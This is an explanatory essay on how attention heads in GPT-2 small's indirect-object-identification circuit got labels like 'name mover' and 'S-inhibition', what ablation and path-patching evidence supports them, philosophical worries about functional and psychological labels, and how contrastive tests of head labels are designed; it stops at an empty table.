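# What labels such as "name mover" and "S-inhibition" claim about attention heads, and how to test them

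## What is an attention head, and how did "name mover" and "S-inhibition" get their names?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. At each point in a text, a head moves information from some of the earlier words to that point. Even a small model has more than a hundred heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts, have given many of them names, such as "name mover", "S-inhibition", "duplicate token" and "induction".

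The names "name mover" and "S-inhibition" come from a study of GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes one kind of sentence and named the attention heads they found along the way. The names sound like job titles, so readers can easily mistake them for settled facts about what each head is for. How well the evidence supports each name depends on what the researchers measured before choosing it, and understanding those measurements requires some knowledge of how the model works.

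### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

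TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that many interpretability researchers use, tests GPT-2 small on a prompt in which John and Mary go to a store. The prompt ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" a logit of 15.35. The 2.74 difference makes "Mary" about fifteen times as probable as "John" (70% against 4.5%).

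Between the input and the logits, GPT-2 small keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token position. The vector starts as a code for the token and its place in the text. It then passes through twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. Each head and MLP adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

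Each head adds its output to the residual stream, and the last step, from residual stream to logits, is nearly linear. A researcher can therefore split the final score of "Mary" into a share for each head. This method is called direct logit attribution.

### What one head computes

MLPs stay within a position, so heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. Each head does this with two sets of weights. Leaving out some scaling factors, the output of a head at position *i* is

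$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*. The matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the QK circuit. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each earlier one, and the comparison yields the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one. The matrix $W_{OV}$ belongs to the OV circuit, and it turns the vector at the source position (its "value") into whatever the head adds at the current position. When researchers write that a head attends, reads or writes, they mean these multiplications.

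Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends and what it writes are separate matters. Suppose a head at the final "to" puts most of its weight on "Mary". Its OV circuit might raise the logit of "Mary", lower it, or write something that only a later head uses, and the attention pattern does not show which. The pattern also does not show that the head carries any information about the word "Mary", because by the later layers the vector at that position may also hold information from elsewhere in the sentence, as noted in TransformerLens.

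Heads also build on each other. By layer 9, more than a hundred earlier heads and MLPs have added to the residual stream, and any earlier head can change where a layer 9 head attends, through its queries or keys, or what it carries, through its values. The best-known case is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with only two attention layers and no MLPs. In a text of the form A B … A, a previous token head first copies information about A onto the position of B. At the second A, the induction head matches that information, attends to B and raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues had already named this head and worked out its mechanism at the level of weights.

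### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Observation shows what goes along with what. To find out whether a head makes a difference, researchers change its output and rerun the model.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. To ablate L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), researchers replace its output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and measure how much less strongly the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues preferred the average because zero is an arbitrary value and gave them noisy results. They computed it over sentences with three unrelated names, in which someone other than Mary or John hands over the drink. An average over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name repeats, because all of those sentences repeat one.

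Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. One saves a component's output on the Louvre prompt, inserts it during a run on the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". This tests only how the model processes the differences between the two prompts. Both are in English and concern the location of a landmark, so patching a component that handles only those features will have no effect. In the sentence about Mary and John, swapping the second "John" for "Mary" changes which name is the right answer. Swapping it for a third name removes the repetition, and so reveals different components.

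Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to a chosen route. For example, one feeds L8H6's output from a three-name prompt into the query of L9H9 and nowhere else. The procedure takes several runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and the altered prompt, and save all activations.
2. Run the original again with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered prompt. MLPs respond as usual.
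3. Record what the receiver would have got as input in that run.
4. Run the original a last time, with only the receiver's input changed, and measure the logits.

Because the other heads stay frozen in step 2, any effect must have reached the receiver without passing through a third head. Ordinary patching cannot separate direct effects from those that pass through other heads, and the names "name mover" and "S-inhibition" both depended on that distinction.

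### The task

Wang and colleagues studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a reader would complete with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), after the grammatical role of the missing word. They labeled four positions in the prompt. IO is the name that occurs once (Mary). S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the repeated name (John), which is the subject of the second clause. END is the last token, where the model makes its prediction. They generated the prompts from 15 templates and 100 English first names, with IO before S1 in some prompts and after it in others.

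The main measure was the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. But the mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, and much of the remaining probability went to continuations like "the" or "them". The logit difference ignores these by design, so the study examines how the model chooses between two names and doesn't explain how it comes to expect a name.

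A short algorithm is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the one that is left.

*Interpretability in the Wild* proposes that 26 of the model's 144 heads, sorted into seven classes, carry out something like this procedure. The paper calls this set a circuit, meaning a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. (The abstract in its ICLR 2023 listing gives 28 heads, but the full paper gives 26.)

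The researchers worked backwards from the output. At each step, they used path patching to find the heads that fed into the stage they had just explained. They then looked at where those heads attended, guessed what the heads did, and named the group. They ran further tests afterwards, but more for some groups than for others.

### Name movers

"Interpretability in the Wild" first looked for heads that affect the logits directly. It replaced each head's direct contribution at END with the one from the matching three-name prompt. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. Patching L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads normally favour the correct name. Patching L10H7 and L11H10 greatly increased it.

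The heads in the first group attended strongly from END to IO, with an average attention weight of 0.59. The researchers therefore guessed that these heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to, and called them name movers. They chose the label before running the main tests of this hypothesis.

One of two follow-up tests used 500 samples to compare how much a head attended to a name with how far its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81. This shows a link between attention and output only for the two names in each sentence, and only on IOI prompts.

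The other test isolates the OV circuit. It multiplies the residual stream at a name's position, taken after the first MLP, by the head's OV matrix and converts the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

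That is good evidence for "mover", at least in the sense that attention to a name promotes the same name. It is weaker evidence for "name", because the test inputs were all names and a head that copies any token would have done just as well. The top-five rule is also only one of several workable ways to define copying. Elhage and colleagues, who tried to detect copying from the weights of small models, found several reasonable definitions, none fully robust. They mention heads in somewhat larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without reproducing any single token.

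The copy score also doesn't explain why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Their OV circuits would copy "John" just as readily, so whatever distinguishes the two names must affect where these heads attend.

### S-inhibition heads

An earlier head could influence a name mover through its values, its keys or its query. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because these seemed only to carry the name. They also expected the key at IO to matter little, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and the vector at "Mary" cannot contain information about a later repetition. That left the query, which the model computes at END, after both mentions of John.

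Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to IO. These heads therefore normally reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John", which is why they are called S-inhibition heads.

The name "S-inhibition" rests on a different sort of evidence from "name mover". It describes a change in *other* heads, and the four S-inhibition heads hardly attend to the position they are said to inhibit. From END they attend mostly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51. "Interpretability in the Wild" infers that they pick up information there about the repeated name and its position, and add it to the residual stream at END, where it alters the name movers' queries. The paper does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2 and lists this as an open problem.

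The TransformerLens tutorial supports the general picture with a different method, patching a head's values and its attention pattern separately on eight prompts. For L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, the effect came from patching the values, which fits heads that always attend to S2 and pass on information from it. For L9H9, it came from patching the attention pattern, which fits a head that copies whatever it attends to. The tutorial's author already knew the published result, so this is a small replication rather than an independent discovery.

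The "S" in "S-inhibition" comes from the researchers' notation for their own prompts. Most text has no S1 or S2, so the label doesn't describe what these heads do there.

### The rest of the circuit

The other five classes got their names in a similar way, some from an attention pattern and some from an effect.

| Class | Heads | Observation behind the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend from END to IO and raise the logit of the name they attend to |
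| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Patching them raises the name movers' attention to S1 |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from S2 back to S1 |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from S2 to the token after S1 |
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Attend to the token just before, and affect the induction heads' keys |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names as name movers do, but lower their logits |
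| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Affect the logits noticeably once the name movers are gone |

Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and Wang and colleagues supposed that they copy the position of the earlier mention. Induction heads seem to supply similar information by attending to the token after the first "John", which they find with the help of previous token heads. Unlike "S-inhibition", the names of these classes imply an attention pattern on any text that contains a repetition, so Wang and colleagues could test them by running the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three heads that attended most to a token's earlier copy. L2H2 and L4H11 had the two highest scores for attention to the previous token, and L5H5 and L6H9 were among the top five for the induction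 pattern.

Some heads in a class did less well. L0H10 did not show up in the duplicate token test, and "Interpretability in the Wild" describes it as "fuzzy". The paper uses the same word for the induction heads L5H8 and L5H9, whose attention on IOI prompts was either weak or spread over other tokens.

Negative name movers do nearly the opposite of what name movers do. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, their copy score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. "Interpretability in the Wild" speculates that they help the model hedge, reducing its loss when it is wrong, but does not test the idea. Later work calls one of them, L10H7, a copy suppression head.

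Backup name movers are the most loosely defined group. Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads then contributed more. "Interpretability in the Wild" identifies eight of these heads, using a 2% threshold that it calls arbitrary. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to IO and S1 and copied both, one attended more to S1, and one attended to S2. The eight are grouped by their effect after an intervention, and the name does not describe how they behave in an intact model.

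### What the authors did not check

Under the heading "Missing validations and caveats", Wang and colleagues listed checks they had left out for lack of time. For the duplicate token heads, they would have wanted to examine the QK matrix, to see whether it detects identical tokens, and the OV matrix, to see whether it copies information about position. For the induction heads, they had not repeated the weight-level analysis of Elhage and colleagues. That omission matters because these heads were named for their attention pattern, but their contribution to the task is different. An induction head in the original sense predicts the token that followed the current one last time, while the output of these heads signals where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works.

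They also left the MLPs largely unexamined. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name.

The paper does contain systematic tests of the circuit as a whole. With every head outside the circuit ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. Removing any head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference under at least one condition. The paper also compares the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The results stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst case found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete. These tests concern which heads belong in the circuit, and a head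 that belongs there can still have the wrong name.

### How the names spread

These results come from a 2022 study of one small model, using sentences from 15 templates. When Wang and colleagues first looked at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, its behaviour seemed more complex because some of the heads that directly affected the logits did not attend to IO and S. A year later, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in that model and found much the same steps in a task about the colours of objects. The 2022 study is discussed here mainly because it introduced the names, rather than as a guide to today's models.

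The names spread to later work, but their definitions changed. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, groups dozens of named heads by four stages of human thought. It puts "name mover" under the identification of information in the context, and "inhibition", without the S, under "latent reasoning". The survey defines an inhibition head as one that suppresses a piece of information to reduce its logit. In the original work, Wang and colleagues observed that other heads paid less attention to S1. The survey also describes negative name movers as preventing the transfer of names to the end of the sentence, whereas the original heads do attend to the name from END, and then write output that lowers its logit.

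New experiments also build on the labels. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how models respond when researchers alter their components, uses the published IOI circuit as an outside check on its theory because others had assigned the heads their roles before the study began.

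## Does a head's name claim an intention, a function or only an effect?

Calling a head an "S-inhibition head" could be a claim about where it attends, what it writes, what changes when researchers remove it, what role it plays in a task, or what it is for. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a head can attend heavily to a word without influencing the output, and researchers can measure a large effect from removing a head without knowing what it writes. Wang and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads have an effect and made a good case that they play a role in one kind of sentence. They did not study what the heads are for, and their findings don't require crediting a head with an intention.

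### Five claims in one name

| Claim | What it would mean for the S-inhibition heads | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | From END, they attend to certain words | Attention weights over many prompts |
| Output | They write certain information at END | Analysis of the OV circuit, or prompts that alter one piece of information at a time |
| Effect | Without their output, the name movers attend more to S1 | Ablation or patching |
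| Role | They carry out the step "drop the repeated name" | Patching along routes, plus an account of the other steps |
| Purpose | They exist, or have the weights they have, because they keep repeated names out of the prediction | The history of the model's training |

As a claim about attention, "S-inhibition" is misleading, because the heads attend mostly to the second "John" and the inhibition concerns the first.

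The name also doesn't describe what the heads write. Wang and colleagues found two kinds of information in the heads' output. The "token signal" carries the identity of the repeated name and steers the name movers away from "John" wherever "John" occurs. The "position signal" carries the location of S1 and steers them away from that location, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two using prompts that kept one signal and inverted the other. Both signals affected the name movers' attention, the position signal more strongly, and together they accounted for the whole average gap between attention to IO and to S1. "Repeated-name pointer" would describe this output at least as well as "S-inhibition".

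The name "S-inhibition" rests on an effect, the shift in the name movers' attention after the researchers patched these heads. They replaced the heads' output with output from a three-name prompt rather than removing the heads, so the measured effect comes from what the heads carry about this particular pair of names. The swap left in place anything the heads write on every prompt of that form.

Wang and colleagues also make a stronger claim, about the heads' role. Their summary of the circuit says that these heads "remove duplicate tokens from Name Mover Heads' attention", which matches the second step of the three-step algorithm. To support this, they showed that the heads depend on the earlier duplicate token and induction heads and act through the name movers' queries. When they altered only the position information coming from those earlier heads, the logit difference fell by at least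 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its positions produced less than 8% of that fall. These results are fairly strong evidence of a role in IOI sentences, but they don't show whether the heads play the same role in other text.

The study offers only untested guesses about purpose, and they concern other heads. One is that negative name movers hedge. Another is that backup name movers exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

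A descriptive label, such as "previous token head", describes what a head attends to or outputs. A causal label, such as "S-inhibition", claims that the head has a certain effect or role. "Name mover" is partly descriptive and partly causal. The word "mechanistic" is similarly ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that some researchers reserve it for work that identifies causes, while others use it for any inspection of a model's internals. A label from a paper on mechanistic interpretability may therefore rest only on an attention pattern.

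### What it would take for a head to have an intention

If a woman walking to the station finds the road closed and takes another, her change of route suggests that reaching the station is her goal. She can also tell whether she has arrived. Philosophers disagree about what else an intention requires, such as beliefs or desires, but a single attention head can't even change its route to a goal or tell whether it has reached one.

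L7H9's weights are fixed after training, so its output at END depends only on what the first seven layers have put into the residual stream. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and within one pass through the model no information travels from them back to layer 7. L7H9 therefore can't detect whether attention to S1 went down, or change its output if it didn't. If a researcher ablates L9H9, L7H9's output at END stays exactly the same.

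The backup name movers come closer to goal-directed behavior. When the three name movers are removed, other heads contribute more and the model still prefers "Mary", so it reaches the same result by different means. But this is a property of the later layers together, so anyone who sees a goal here would have to attribute it to the model, or to a large part of it, and not to one head.

### Wishful mnemonics

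People worried about job-title names long before neural language models existed. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) made fun of AI programmers, himself included, for giving pieces of code names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He called these names wishful mnemonics, which the programmer Ireson-Paine later described as names for what you would like a program to do, rather than what it does. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he ought to demonstrate, and is himself the person he is most likely to mislead. McDermott suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

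Attention heads are slightly different, because nobody wrote L7H9 to inhibit anything and researchers labeled it only after an experiment. McDermott's test is also easy to run on heads, since they already have neutral names. "L7H9" is as uninformative as "G0034". "The S-inhibition heads inhibit attention to S1" becomes "when L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 lose their information about the repeated name, the name movers attend more to the first 'John'", which is clumsy but keeps everything the researchers measured.

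Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived the complaint for neural networks. She argues that if a machine had learned something in the human sense, we would expect it to use what it learned in other contexts, which machines often cannot do. She makes the same point about the names of tests. A benchmark for "language understanding" measures a very limited version of that ability, but headlines then say that a machine understands language.

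Her point also applies to the name of the IOI task, "indirect object identification", which sounds like a grammatical skill. The algorithm that solves the task drops whichever name occurs twice and doesn't use the notion of an object, so a model can do very well on these prompts without identifying indirect objects in general.

### Do psychological words apply to parts at all?

McDermott allowed that a name could be justified, but Bennett and Hacker (2003), in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, did not. They criticized neuroscientists who write that the brain believes, decides or interprets. They argued that modern neuroscientists rejected Descartes's separate mind but put the brain in its place and kept the rest of his scheme.

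Smit and Hacker (2014), in *Seven Misconceptions About the Mereological Fallacy*, define the mereological fallacy (mereology is the study of parts and wholes) as ascribing to parts of an animal psychological predicates that apply only to the behaving animal as a whole. They concede that "fallacy" is not quite the right word, since the mistake is an incoherent way of speaking and not an invalid argument. If they are right, no experiment could show that a head decides or wants something, because those words have no meaning when applied to a head.

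This view is controversial among philosophers, and even if it were correct, it would not rule out most of the names in the IOI circuit. "Previous token", "duplicate token" and "mover" are not psychological terms. "Inhibition" has a psychological sense, in which a person inhibits an impulse, and a physiological one, in which one neuron inhibits another. The objection applies only to the psychological sense. It would be a stronger objection to calling something a "decision-making head", stronger even than it is to saying that a brain decides, because a brain at least belongs to an animal that makes decisions, whereas people still dispute whether a language model makes them.

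Many researchers would reply that they don't mean to claim an intention. We say that the heart pumps without thinking that it intends to. Mitchell partly accepts this reply. She agrees that engineers know their systems do not read or think as people do, but argues that the shorthand still misleads the public and journalists, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems.

The heart is a safe example because "pump" has a plain physical meaning that anyone can check against a beating heart.

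"Inhibit" is just as safe when the writer states what is reduced and where, but it can cause confusion when the writer omits that detail. The survey by Zheng and colleagues, for instance, applied "inhibition" to a different effect. Specialists made this mistake, and it didn't require believing that heads have intentions.

### Two meanings of "function"

"The heart pumps" is also the standard example of a function. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate explanations that refer to functional roles. Philosophers have two main accounts of why pumping is the heart's function, and these accounts give different answers for attention heads.

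In Robert Cummins's causal-role account, set out in 1975, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, within an analysis that explains that capacity. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood, regardless of how the heart came to exist. A part's function also depends on which capacity we want to explain. If we want to explain how doctors diagnose heart disease by listening, the heart's thumping has a function too.

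A head can have several functions in this sense. Induction heads can help continue a repeated sequence and locate the first "John", and these functions don't conflict because they concern different capacities. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that a network has no single correct decomposition, and that the best one depends on what researchers want to explain or control. To establish a causal-role function, researchers need to know what the head computes and how the rest of the model uses the result. Wang and colleagues established much of this for the S-inhibition heads, but only for the capacity to choose between two names.

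Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan developed the other account, in which a function is a selected effect. Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has the function Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Millikan's version, from 1984, relies on a history of copying. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals leave descendants. The thumping sound did not help, so it is a side effect. This account also explains malfunction, since a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping.

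Whether training counts as selection depends on how closely it must resemble biological selection. Gradient descent, the procedure that sets a model's weights, repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. The effects of L7H9's earlier weights therefore help to explain its present ones, which comes close to Wright's formula. But GPT-2 small had 144 heads before training began and would have kept them all whatever they did, so training explains a head's weights but not its existence. Millikan's basic account also requires that items reproduce and die out, and heads did neither. She does allow derived functions, which a thing inherits from the mechanism that produced it, and a head might get one from a training procedure that engineers designed to reduce loss.

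Even on the generous reading, the evidence would have to come from training. Researchers could track L7H9 across copies of the model saved during training, or train a new model on text without repeated names and see whether similar heads still form. Wang and colleagues did neither. They also measured a logit difference rather than the loss that training reduced. Sentences like the ones they tested can only have been a small part of GPT-2's training text, so any selected function of L7H9 is probably broader than its label suggests. Later work on L10H7, the copy suppression head, did measure an effect on the model's loss.

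The word "goal" can describe a computation without attributing a wish to any part of it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing information processing. The computational level covers the goal of a computation and why it is appropriate, the algorithmic level covers the procedure, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery. For IOI, the goal is to choose the name that occurs once, the procedure is to find the names and drop the repeated one, and the machinery multiplies matrices. "S-inhibition" names a step in the procedure, while the goal in Marr's sense belongs to the whole computation.

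### The Donkey Kong transistor

Inferring a part's function from the ability that disappears when it is removed can be badly wrong. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017) by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and games consoles. Engineers designed the chip, so its workings were already known and the researchers could check the methods' results against them.

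The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors and ran three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were necessary for all three games, some for only one, and many for none. By the usual reasoning, a transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong would count as a Donkey Kong transistor.

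No transistor is specific to one game. The transistors carry out simple, general operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game happened to depend on an operation that the other two could start without. The removal results were accurate, but they showed only what each game needed, not what the transistor did. Testing a fourth program that used the same operation would have exposed the mistake of tying the transistor to one game.

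The comparison with attention heads is limited because a transistor is just a switch, while a head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 weights and could do something much more specialised. Wang and colleagues also had more evidence than a list of failures, because they traced where the information came from and where it went. Still, they chose the name "S-inhibition" after studying the model on only one task.

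### "Cognitive heads"

More recent labels claim much more than "S-inhibition" does. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families for heads responsible for eight human cognitive functions, including retrieval, knowledge recall, mathematical calculation and decision-making.

They had GPT-4o split questions from five reasoning benchmarks into smaller ones, each tagged with one cognitive function. Human annotators checked the results, which left 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions. They then recorded the output of every head while a model answered, and trained a classifier to predict the tag from those outputs. They called a head a retrieval head if it contributed strongly to the classifier's prediction of "retrieval".

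At this stage the labels rest only on correlations. A classifier can often tell a calculation from a grammar question by its digits, so a head that responds to digits would look like a calculation head. Ma and colleagues therefore masked the heads, multiplying their output by a tiny factor such as 0.001, and compared the results with masking the same number of random heads. Their main accuracy measure was the share of answers that stayed close to the model's original answer, so it measured how much masking changed the answers, not whether they were correct.

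Masking the labelled heads often did far more damage than masking random heads. In Llama3.1-8B, masking random heads left 85% of retrieval answers intact, while masking retrieval heads left 8%. For decision-making, the figures were 91% and 5%. But masking calculation heads in Llama3.2-3B did less damage than masking random heads, leaving 80% of calculation answers intact rather than 70%. The same was true, by a small margin, of logical reasoning in Qwen3-8B and recall in Yi-1.5-6B.

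Random heads are a weak control, however. They match the labelled heads in number but not in layer or in general importance to the model. If the classifier picks out heads that matter for almost everything, masking them will do more damage than masking random heads, whatever their labels. A better comparison sets one label against another, and Ma and colleagues made it for retrieval and recall. These are their results for Llama3.1-8B:

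| Heads masked | Retrieval answers that survived | Recall answers that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| Recall | 75.3% | 38.4% |

The retrieval column fits the labels very well, but the recall column doesn't, because masking the retrieval heads disrupted recall slightly more than masking the recall heads did. On a second measure of similarity between answers, masking the recall heads disrupted recall more, as expected, and in Qwen3-8B the results fit both labels on both measures. The evidence therefore supports some division of labour, but in Llama3.1-8B it doesn't show that the "retrieval" heads are specific to retrieval.

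Amplifying the heads distinguished the labels even less. On 100 school mathematics problems, amplifying either the calculation heads or the "semantic understanding" heads raised Llama3.1-8B's score from 82 to 84. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed each head has one function, though a head may have several or change function with context.

### The "white bear" study

In a 1987 psychology experiment, people told not to think about a white bear found the thought hard to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in language models. A typical prompt asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment. One version then told it to include a white bear, another told it not to mention one, and a third didn't bring up the subject. Other versions prohibited a description of the animal without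 naming it, or prohibited something unrelated, such as flowers.

The researchers trained linear classifiers (probes) to detect the concept in the model's internal activations. The prohibited concept remained detectable even when the model avoided the word. It was usually most detectable when the model was asked to include it, less when it was prohibited, and much less when it wasn't mentioned. The full white bear effect would require prohibition to make the concept more detectable than a request to include it, and the experiments did not consistently show that.

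The attention results were also mixed. On average, the model attended slightly less to the concept's tokens under prohibition than under a request. A few heads in the middle layers attended to them more, most of all layer 14, head 4, whose attention to those tokens was 0.068 higher under prohibition. This result doesn't justify calling it a "thought suppression" or "monitoring" head, because the two prompts differ in wording as well as in what they ask for, and a head that attends to whatever follows "do not mention" would give the same result. In the comparison with unrelated prohibitions, the average difference in attention was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.55), although some individual heads showed larger differences.

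Ramnauth and Scassellati claim less in their paper than in its title. They decline to interpret single heads as encoding particular concepts, and they describe their evidence as correlational. They did not ablate layer 14, head 4, so for now their finding about that head concerns only its attention.

### Roles that belong to groups

All these labels depend on the assumption that a single head is the right thing to name. Williams and colleagues doubt this because heads and neurons often don't match meaningful roles. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a strict school of thought that accepts only a complete causal path from input to output as an explanation. By that standard, an induction head is only part of an explanation, which must also cover how the model recognises the repetition and what it does afterwards.

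Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, raise a more technical objection, and give name movers as an example of the habit they criticise. They took a model's internal state at the end of an instruction, such as one to state whether an animal can fly, and inserted it into a run where the model saw only the animal. They then measured how far the right answer rose in the model's ranking. Inserting the states from two layers together often helped more than the sum of the two separate improvements:

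$$f(\{i, j\}) > f(i) + f(j)$$

Here $f$ is the improvement from inserting the states of the listed layers. If one component matters only when another is active, testing each one alone will underestimate both. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whole-layer states in OLMo-2 models, so they did not show that the heads of the IOI circuit combine this way.

That circuit does have the opposite problem, because the backup name movers can take over from the name movers. A researcher who only ablated the name movers would conclude that they hardly mattered.

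A role can still be real if it belongs to a group of heads whose members contribute in different amounts or ways. But the label should then go to the group until someone has tested the members. Wang and colleagues found the four S-inhibition heads one at a time, through each head's effect on the logit difference, but they reported the shift in attention that gave the heads their name only for all four patched together.

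## How is a contrastive label test designed?

A contrastive label test uses prompts on which a head's label and a rival description predict different results. The prompts that originally suggested the label usually can't distinguish the two, because the rival description fits them too. The term describes a family of experiments and is not the name of an established method.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ran a contrastive label test on Pythia-14M, a very small language model, to find heads that help it separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Two heads in the third layer attended strongly from "lamb" to the clue, the word before it, and they began to do so at about the point in training when the model got better at separating the meanings. These results fit both "disambiguation head" and "attends one token back",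 because the clue always came directly before the noun. Rivière and Trott therefore put a nearly empty phrase, such as "kind of", between the two words. One head still attended to the clue, while the other now attended mainly to "of". Even the first head had a narrow range, because when the clue was a verb, as in "polished the case", an almost entirely different set of heads attended to it.

A test of this kind has six steps:

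1. Write the label as a prediction about inputs that nobody has tried yet.
2. List rival labels that fit the existing data.
3. Find inputs on which the labels disagree.
4. Match everything else between those inputs.
5. Fix the measure and the threshold before looking at any results.
6. Run the test on names and templates that played no part in the earlier steps.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if it would probably have exposed a flaw in the claim if there were one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses her idea to check whether predictive software measures what it is supposed to measure, and it applies just as well to attention heads. Testing a head on another thousand sentences that name Mary first and John second would add little support for the label "name mover", because a head that copies the first name would also pass.

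### "Name mover" and its rivals

If a head is a name mover, then from END it should attend more to IO than to S1, wherever the two names appear, and raise the logit of the name it attends to. The word "name" implies that the head does this for names and not for words in general. The label is therefore narrower than the original guess by Wang and colleagues, which would cover any word the head attends to.

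Other descriptions fit much of the same data. The head might copy whatever is in a particular position, such as the first name in the sentence. The original prompts used both orders of the names. If the orders were evenly balanced, a head that put all its attention on the first name would give IO an average weight of 0.5. The name movers' average was 0.59, which rules out attention to the first name alone, but a head could still attend partly by position and partly by role.

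The head might instead copy the most salient name. Salience usually comes from repetition and recency, which both favour John, so a head that relied on them would have promoted the wrong name. But a name can also stand out because the text has *not* repeated it, which favours Mary. Researchers have to define salience beforehand, since otherwise it can explain any result.

The head might also copy any token it attends to, which the copy score did not rule out. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers affected next-token prediction in repeated sequences of random tokens, and very few of those tokens could have been names.

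The prompts below separate these descriptions. "Favoured position" here means the first of the two people, and "most salient" means the least repeated name.

| Prompt | Name mover | Most salient name | Favoured position | Any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
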